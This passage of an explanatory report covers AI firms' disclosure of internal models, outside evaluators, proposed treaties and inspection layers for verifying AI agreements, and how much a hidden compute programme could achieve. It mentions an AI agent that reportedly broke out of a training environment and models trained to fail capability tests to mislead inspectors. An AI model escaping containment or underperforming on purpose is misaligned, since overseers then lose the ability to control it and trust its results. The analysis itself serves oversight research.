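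Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. A firm has most reason to keep this kind of model to itself, but the reports would go to officials, not the public.

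### Evaluators inside the firms

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outside evaluators see more than the companies must publish by law. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

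Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

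METR's access had other limits. It worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also depends on companies inviting it, unlike international nuclear inspectors, whose access is backed by a treaty, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

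Even so, METR published conclusions that Anthropic had not offered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, and a delay of a few months could be as long as a firm's whole lead over its rivals.

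Test results can also understate what a model can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Why firms talk, and why they stay quiet

A firm that depends on investors, customers and recruits has reason to show its strength. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had recently gone public, so it now has many more investors to impress. US securities law forbids listed companies from misleading investors about anything important, but it generally lets them stay silent about a research result.

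Rivalry can also encourage disclosure. Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss figures, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data and that Anthropic was responding in kind. Commentators had been asking Anthropic to publish its figures, and silence would have become awkward.

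Firms stay quiet mainly because rivals learn from what they publish. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Firms have more reason to stay quiet as models become useful for AI research, because they can then recoup the cost of a model by using it internally, without selling it.

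Investors and customers want to know that a firm is ahead, which it can show with a benchmark score or a product. They rarely need to know how the firm achieved this. A commercial firm is therefore likely to reveal its rough position within months but keep its training methods and newest model private for longer.

Some people think the public should learn much more. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence that METR could not publish. IFP wants firms to report, among other things, how far their internal models surpass their public ones. It thinks rivals would learn little from most general technical measures, because the leading American and Chinese laboratories already understand them well.

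But IFP opposes making such disclosure compulsory, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and safety incidents. It also accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and that publishing a breakthrough unknown to foreign firms could harm American interests. As the Soviet bomb programme showed, merely knowing that a method works can help a rival. Thieves could also use a public list of the strongest internal models to choose which ones to steal.

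Figures that firms are required to publish could also mislead. Firms measure loss on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so a table of their scores might rank them wrongly. If a law required firms to publish a particular internal measurement, some might stop making it. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid several of these problems, but the public and foreign governments would still have to guess. The regulator would also need staff who can tell when a report is incomplete.

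## Could an international agreement expose a hidden programme?

No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI chips or data centres, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. The latest step towards cooperation is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026.

Companies that sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promise to disclose what their models can do and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They also promise to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents.

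The Paris Call would expose little that a signatory wanted to hide. It requires no list of chips or sites and gives nobody a right to inspect. It mentions internal use only in connection with shutting models down, so a firm could reasonably read the promise to disclose capabilities as covering only released models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

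### Three tasks for inspectors

An effective inspection regime would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and check what the known chips are doing.

Finding existing chips is probably the hardest part, because nobody kept a register when they were sold. Analysts can trace most of them to a company, but about 4.5 million H100e are still untraced. Most of their owners would presumably report them if the law required it, but a secret programme would not, so the few per cent still unreported would matter most.

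New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. A register could record each chip's serial number at the factory and every later sale. Today the main gap is China's factories, but an agreement that included China could let foreign inspectors count chips there too.

Tracking new chips gradually makes up for failing to find old ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips from before the agreement would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. An agreement that stopped progress would lose this advantage, since old chips would stay useful for longer.

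Inspectors also have to check how owners use their declared chips, since a company could hide work in part of a registered data centre, much as Iraq hid nuclear weapons work at its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest of the three main proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI wrote in 2025. It would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern it through a council that other powers could join.

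The coalition would first locate existing chips. Owners would have to report their chips, while police and intelligence agencies looked for unreported ones using sales records, electricity data, whistleblower reports and inspections of suspicious sites. The coalition would also track new chips to prevent smuggling. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would at first have constant physical access to the chips, and would start by checking whether the chips were being used to train a new model or run an existing one. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could do some of this checking.

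The draft treaty also limits the size of training runs:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22 operations, anyone can train a model freely.

The treaty requires approval for training above 10^22 operations and bans it above 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so a model on that scale would be banned. A single group of sixteen H100s, which is below the limit on chips, could pass the approval threshold in about nine days if it ran at 40% of its 8-bit peak, but would need two and a half years to reach the ban.

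The 16-chip rule would make it much easier to act once a hidden site is found. At present, an analyst who finds an unreported data centre still has to work out what it is for. Under the treaty, the site's existence would itself be a violation, as an undeclared stock of enriched uranium is now. But a site just above the limit draws several hundred times less power than the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognise, so inspectors would have to find it through purchase records, electricity companies or people who knew about it. Training a frontier model would require either many such sites or a few large ones, which would give inspectors more chances to detect the programme.

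MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so it set the limits low. Better methods would also let developers achieve more within the same limit. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving two- to sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now would match a run of 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations today. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Compliance would be much harder to check than for chips, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a data centre.

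MIRI accepts that the treaty would also give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. MIRI says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that waiting could make verification harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, examines how states could check compliance with any rule on large-scale AI, rather than arguing for a particular limit. Large-scale here means work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A rule might, for example, require developers to test each frontier model for weapons-related abilities before releasing it widely.

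A state would first declare its models, data and code, preferably in a form that kept the contents confidential. Inspectors would check that the declared work had really produced the declared models, and that the models met the agreed rules. They would then account for everything else the known data centres had done, and search for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for these jobs:

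| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Each chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the computing a site has done with what it declared, and repeat part of the work elsewhere | Engineers have not solved some of the technical problems |
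| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors would mainly catch unreported work at registered sites, because someone has to install them first. To find an unregistered site, inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The report treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It also suggests that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what they were prevented from seeing.

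Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Until research advances considerably, a determined state could probably get around the chip features and devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues also point out that even perfect verification might not prevent the danger if the rule was badly chosen.

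### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about how an agreement could work. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A would let countries keep building data centres while it slowed the discovery of better algorithms. It relies on audited sites and a target for the share of the world's chips that the authorities can track. An undeclared site would show up as a gap in the count, because chips would have left a factory without arriving at a site known to auditors.

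Even a high tracking target could miss a lot of computing power. The world has roughly 20 million H100e, so tracking 95% would leave a million unaccounted for, and tracking 99% would leave 200,000. The gap would grow as countries built more data centres. If the world's stock grew tenfold, the untracked 1% would be two million H100e.

Plan A would make researchers share their ideas with the public, and readers who discussed it online disagreed about how open AI research should be. One reader wanted to restrict research to people with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments could probably run covert projects, so if their observers learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each government could secretly use it at home. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the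 plan, was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

Publishing ideas would give a hidden programme free access to everyone else's discoveries, but a laboratory that stopped publishing while keeping its staff would stand out more than it would today. The AI Futures Project concedes that a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

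### How much do extra layers help?

Inspectors who use several methods can catch violations that a single method would miss. Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of one another. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they would catch 87.5% of violations. Six such methods would catch 98.4%.

This calculation is too optimistic if one weakness can defeat every method. For example, suppose that in 20% of violations the chips never entered the register. Nobody has attached sensors to them, inspectors do not know which building to visit, and the staff are not on any list for interviews. If each method still catches half of violations overall, it must catch 62.5% of the other 80%. Three methods together then catch

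0.8 × (1 − 0.375^3) ≈ 76%

The table shows how the result changes with the share of violations that no method can detect. Each method still catches half of all violations on its own.

| Violations that evade every method | Caught by three methods | Caught by six methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a fifth of violations evade every detection method, inspectors can never catch more than 80% of violations, however many methods they add. They would do better to look for the weakness those methods share.

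Some of the six layers could fail together, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". A small, loyal team would make whistleblowers, interviews and spies all less effective, and AI agents that do research could make such teams more common. Chip features, taps and sensors are all most useful on chips that inspectors already know about. In the worst case, the six layers would work like two independent ones. If each of those caught half of violations, together they would catch 75%.

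More methods also produce more false alarms. If three methods each wrongly flag 5% of honest sites, and their errors are independent, about 14% of honest sites will set off at least one alarm. Inspectors would need a way to follow up these alarms without causing a diplomatic crisis each time.

### When inspection helps an attacker

A state may have reasons to refuse inspection even if it is obeying the rules. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the most general one in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to reassure a rival that the state is not cheating, but what they see may also help the rival attack, for instance by revealing where the weapons are or how weak the defences have become. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the rival without endangering the state. Coe and Vaynman argue that there is often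 no such level, which would explain why states so often build weapons when an agreement would be cheaper for everyone.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had some reason to fear that inspections would help its enemies. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

The problem could be worse for AI. An inspector with access to a laboratory's computers might copy its best model, whereas one who saw a nuclear warhead could not leave with a working copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could also learn a training method just by seeing that it worked. If states were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, they could use a full list of data centres and their power supplies to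 choose targets.

Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let inspectors learn whether a state is obeying the rules without learning much else. In one version, a laboratory records a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and training data. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if they were changed later. Inspectors then choose some stretches of the training run at random. A small computing cluster that both sides have secured repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match, so the inspectors never see the model.

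These methods could reduce the risk of theft considerably if engineers can make them secure, though each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment. They would reduce the risk of sabotage much less, because somebody would still have to know where the chips are. Much of that information is already available for the largest sites, because commercial satellites photograph them. A state would reveal far more by declaring a small or underground site, so a regime that required complete declarations would place the greatest burden on states that had hidden the most.

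### A limit on how well models predict text

Counting chips does not show how capable a model is. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, laboratories would agree on the limits together and could pass each one only by showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

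The suggested yardstick is perplexity, another way to express the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published a week earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 to about 0.76, which lowered their perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. At a perplexity of 2.1, a model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Altman and Brockman call the measure their "closest approximation of model IQ".

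A limit on perplexity can cover gains that a limit on compute would miss, because a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity without using more chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI proposed limits without saying where the first should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI also says that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a training environment. Someone watching its data centres from outside could not easily have confirmed the pause.

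Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and considered loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he wrote that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset. A laboratory that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure and which has its own safety problems. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply, the laboratory could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

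In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit by studying models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, a frontier that normally gained 15 points a year would still gain about eight under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if laboratories put all their effort into methods the limit did not restrict.

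Using perplexity to enforce a limit would also give a developer a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas most benchmarks reward a high score and so encourage exaggeration. A model can do badly on a test far more easily than it can do well. Inspectors would need to choose the test text themselves and keep it secret, apply the same rules to every laboratory and make sure that they were testing the developer's strongest model.

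### Checking models that nobody has released

To verify unreleased models, inspectors would first have to establish that a laboratory had shown them all of its models. They could use a version of the stocktake that nuclear inspectors do:

unexplained operations = operations the chips performed − operations the laboratory declared

A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak performs about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, a laboratory could hide about 3 × 10^25 operations within that margin. That is 30 times the largest training run that MIRI's treaty would allow. Measuring power use will probably never be precise enough to enforce such a low limit at a large site, so inspectors would need records from the chips or constant access to them.

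Inspectors would also need to know that the model they were given was the one the laboratory had trained, which they could check by repeating parts of the training. A developer could have trained the model to fail certain tests, so inspectors would then need enough time and access to try to bring out abilities that it did not show at first. Since engineers can improve a model long after pretraining, the results of a single test would soon be out of date.

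Laboratories already allow some of this access voluntarily, as Anthropic did with METR. An international regime would need similar access in every country with a frontier laboratory, and the laboratories could not be allowed to withdraw it. Some inspectors would also have to be able to tell when the records were incomplete, and few people outside the inspected companies can do that.

A copied model would be the hardest to find. Inspectors can confirm that a laboratory's declared model is where it should be, but they cannot rule out a second copy. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty could run one copy of a very large model, though it could not have trained the model.

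## How much could a hidden programme achieve?

An AI programme small enough to hide may be too weak to matter, depending on what the state or firm behind it wants. Overtaking the world's best laboratory takes close to that laboratory's computing power, but building a model that finds flaws in a rival's software may take far less.

### The covert project in *Plan A*

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's story, China signs the agreement but secretly keeps some chips. Its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the covert project has 1/200 of the compute that everyone else uses for research.

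In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimated that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute from diverted chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection.

The group then estimated how much a shortage of chips would slow the project. In follow-up notes to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, its best guess is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower. It gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same rule applies to other ratios, a project with *r* times less compute takes longer by a factor of

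6^(log₁₀ *r*)

This helps to explain why the story's covert project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, which puzzled readers because the agreement stops the leading laboratories only about a year before they would have reached it. The group expects such a project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal, so by the formula it would need about 14 years to do one year of their work. The uncertainty is large, since slowdowns of 3.5 and 8 give about 6 and 22 years respectively.

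The number of hidden chips matters just as much. With three times as many, the covert project would need six years instead of 14. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the story, says investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the rest would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Outside researchers can currently trace only about 78% of the world's AI compute to a named company. Investigators with access to sales records would trace more, but the group's confidence depends on them tracing much more.

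A covert project can win only if it progresses fast enough and stays undetected throughout. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both below 10% in its scenario and concludes that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. One reader objected that the project could be worth running even if it never won, because China's real aim might be to slow the United States. But China would get that benefit just by signing the agreement. Cheating would add only a small chance of victory, and could end the agreement if discovered.

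### How long would it take to catch up?

A simpler calculation gives a more favourable answer for the hidden programme. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A hidden programme has 1/200 of the leader's compute, knows all the leader's current methods and never adds a chip. If efficiency triples every year, the programme matches today's leader after

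ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years

Tripling is an assumption from the two- to sixfold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Years to match today's leader |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Efficiency only doubles each year | 7.6 |
| Efficiency grows sixfold each year | 3.0 |
| The programme starts with methods a year out of date | 5.8 |
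| It has its own method that makes training ten times as efficient | 2.7 |
| AI-run research fits two years of progress into one | 2.4 |
| Only half the usual progress works on so few chips | 9.6 |
| It has 1/2,000 of the leader's compute | 6.9 |

Cutting a hidden programme to a tenth of its size delays it by only about two years, because efficiency gains compound. A large improvement in method can more than make up for the delay.

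However, the leader would not normally wait. If the leader gains from the same methods and also quadruples its compute every year, the hidden programme starts about two years behind and is nearly five years behind by the time it reaches the leader's current level. A small hidden programme can close the gap only if something holds the leader back, such as an international agreement. Verification matters most under the strictest treaties, because each hidden chip gives a bigger advantage when everyone else has stopped.

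The calculation is much more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's 14 years, mainly because it assumes that better methods arrive each year on their own. In practice, researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. The group lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if developers could not run large experiments.

A hidden programme could avoid many of those experiments by copying the methods that *Plan A* would make legal laboratories publish. To limit this, *Plan A* would have legal developers make most of their gains by adding compute, which does not leak. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also suggests in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* favouring methods that work only at very large scale and designing software that runs badly on a covert project's chips.

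Stealing a finished model would help more than reading papers, because the thief would match the leader on the first day. The thief would still have few chips for running many copies or training a successor. The AI Futures Project's story assumes that governments eventually agree on whether they can prevent such theft, and the group admits that its plan partly depends on this.

Some readers think a completely different AI design could make 500,000 chips more than enough. One rough and very uncertain estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, similar to the rate of a single H100 chip. A programme that learned to train AI as efficiently as brains learn would no longer need a frontier laboratory's data centres. The group replied that researchers have long considered brain-like designs without success, and that sudden improvements of this kind have rarely been made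 with far less than frontier compute. That is a good reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any given year, but a hidden programme might have a decade to look for one.

A hidden programme that cannot replace its chips is also handicapped over that time. IFP observes that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. Older chips still work after that, but they use far more electricity than rivals' newer chips for the same result, which makes the programme easier to notice.

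### Would many small sites work?

Half a million H100 equivalents would be hard to hide in one place because of the power they would use. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, they would draw about 425 megawatts before cooling. Even chips four times as efficient would draw over 100 megawatts.

The owner could split them into 50 sites of 10,000, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. But then there are 50 places to discover. Suppose outsiders have only a 1% chance of finding any one site in a year, and that finding one exposes the programme. The chance of exposure within five years is

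1 − 0.99^(50 × 5) ≈ 92%

This assumes that the discoveries are independent. If all the sites share a supplier or design, finding one could lead investigators to the others. But if the sites are all equally well disguised, they might all escape notice.

Long-distance links between the sites would also make training harder. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending *Plan A*, the largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

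The thousandfold gap reflects only what developers have done in public. Companies that can build one enormous data centre have little reason to train across dozens of small ones. A state that owned every site and could lay fast cables between them would probably narrow the gap. But nobody has publicly shown that training across many small sites can match training at a single large one, so a programme that relied on this approach would have to solve a research problem before it could start to catch up.

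### An open project for comparison

A national project that did not need to hide could be much larger. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could build by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent the same share of its economy as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Apollo's peak share would be about $244 billion a year today.

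The estimate is about 27 million H100e, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Planned gas-fired power stations could supply this if the government gave the project priority. The table compares the project with smaller ones, assuming each runs for 100 days at 40% of its peak 8-bit performance.

| Programme | H100e | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One site near the limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | 7 × 10^25 |
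| One large site | 100,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Covert project in *Plan A* | 500,000 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Open US national project | 27 million | 2 × 10^29 |

The open project could therefore train a model with more than 50 times as much compute as the covert one. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers normally need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. Their figure is closer to an estimate of what is physically possible than to a forecast.

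Much of the open project's advantage would come from taking over chips that other companies already own. Berg and Ho calculated that merging American companies' compute would give the largest project four to five times its previous compute, even without new construction. A government could not seize most of an industry's chips in secret.

Even the smaller programmes in the table would be substantial by recent standards. Berg and Ho estimate that the largest training run known in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, used about 4 × 10^26 operations. A hidden site with 100,000 H100e could exceed that in 100 days, using better methods than xAI had. A site with 10,000 would need about six days to perform as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 required. A hidden programme might therefore reproduce frontier abilities from a year or two earlier. That would be enough to find software flaws or run a spying operation,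 but well short of the lead that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of.

### Does secrecy slow research?

Researchers usually work better when they can share ideas, because colleagues point out mistakes, competitors try different approaches, and good methods spread. Yet secretive American agencies produced some radical inventions, including reconnaissance satellites. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) uses a formal model to examine whether secrecy helped these agencies innovate.

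In the model, a researcher in a public agency has a risky idea that needs a small pilot study, and a manager decides whether to develop it further. The pilot is politically risky because it may waste money or cause a scandal. In an open agency, the manager knows about the pilot and takes the blame for approving it. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, accept more of the risk personally and tell the manager only if it works.

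A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both might prefer this. Let *p* be the chance that the idea works, *B* its benefit, *C* the blame for approving the pilot, and *s* the share of that blame that falls on a manager who did not know about it. The manager approves an open pilot only if *pB* > *C*, but gains from a secret one if *pB* > *sC*. With *p* = 10%, *B* = 30, *C* = 5 and *s* = 0.2, the expected benefit is 3, which is less than the blame for an open pilot (5) but more than the blame for a secret one (1). A researcher who values success as much as the manager does and faces a personal loss of 2 will go ahead.

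The manager also has a reason not to inspect the laboratory, because doing so would mean either stopping a promising pilot or taking full responsibility for it. Joseph and Poznansky found that managers may choose not to monitor researchers even when monitoring is free and perfectly accurate. Researchers may also hide a pilot from a manager whose goals are identical to their own.

Their two main cases show both sides of this. CORONA produced the first American spy satellites, while MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, became a scandal when it was exposed in the 1970s. The cases illustrate how secrecy can protect a risky idea, but they cannot show how often such ideas succeed.

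Under the model, a hidden AI programme may have an advantage in trying unusual ideas, which it would need because it could not win by adding chips. Joseph and Poznansky think secrecy matters most during early testing, and that even secretive agencies may share information more widely as a project matures. Much of the work of building a frontier AI system comes after that early stage. The model also implies that a government might not know what its own hidden laboratory was doing, which is alarming if the experiments are dangerous.

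Isolation can also slow a programme in other ways. Teams kept apart for security may repeat each other's failed experiments. Narang found that secrecy slowed nuclear programmes. Researchers who cannot publish may prefer to work elsewhere. A hidden programme also has no customers to find its model's faults, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes an objection that developers may need customer interactions to train powerful models. AI agents could generate some of the missing tasks and feedback, but nobody knows how well they would replace millions of users. If isolation reduced the yearly progress of the programme in the earlier calculation by a quarter, catching up would take 6.4 years instead of 4.8.

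### Hidden or merely understated?

A known laboratory that hides its best results avoids most of these problems. It can buy chips openly, hire well-known researchers and learn from customers who use its second-best model.

| | Fully hidden project | Known project that understates its results |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of H100e | Millions of H100e |
| Starting point | Years behind the leader | Possibly the leader |
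| Main risk of exposure | Discovery of a site, a chip purchase or an insider's report | An insider's report, a stolen file or an outside evaluator |
| What outsiders learn if they find it | That a programme exists, and perhaps that its owner broke a treaty | That a familiar programme is stronger than they thought |
| Likely gain | A recent frontier model, or a small chance of a breakthrough | Months of extra lead, or more if research accelerates |

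On these estimates, a laboratory could get more computing power, at less risk, by understating its work than by running a covert project. Suppose a leading laboratory has 15 million H100e, 30 times as many as the covert project in *Plan A*. If it used 5% of them, or 750,000 H100e, for unreported work, that would exceed the covert project's entire stock. Satellites could not distinguish those chips from the others around them.

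A company that must attract customers can't understate its AI's abilities for as long as a small hidden laboratory can, and more people would know the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also mentions the objection that foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover such an important development anyway. But a company that was already ahead might need secrecy for only a few months, while a hidden project would need it for years.

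Forethought thinks this danger would grow under *Plan A* as countries built more data centres. It cites an estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033 the world would have 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks. A laboratory that secretly broke the rules at a declared site might complete an intelligence explosion before inspectors agreed on what they were seeing.

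*Plan A* tries to deter this by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Forethought also warns that a delay of even a few days could be too long. Inspectors' hardest task under such an agreement might therefore be watching the data centres they already know about.
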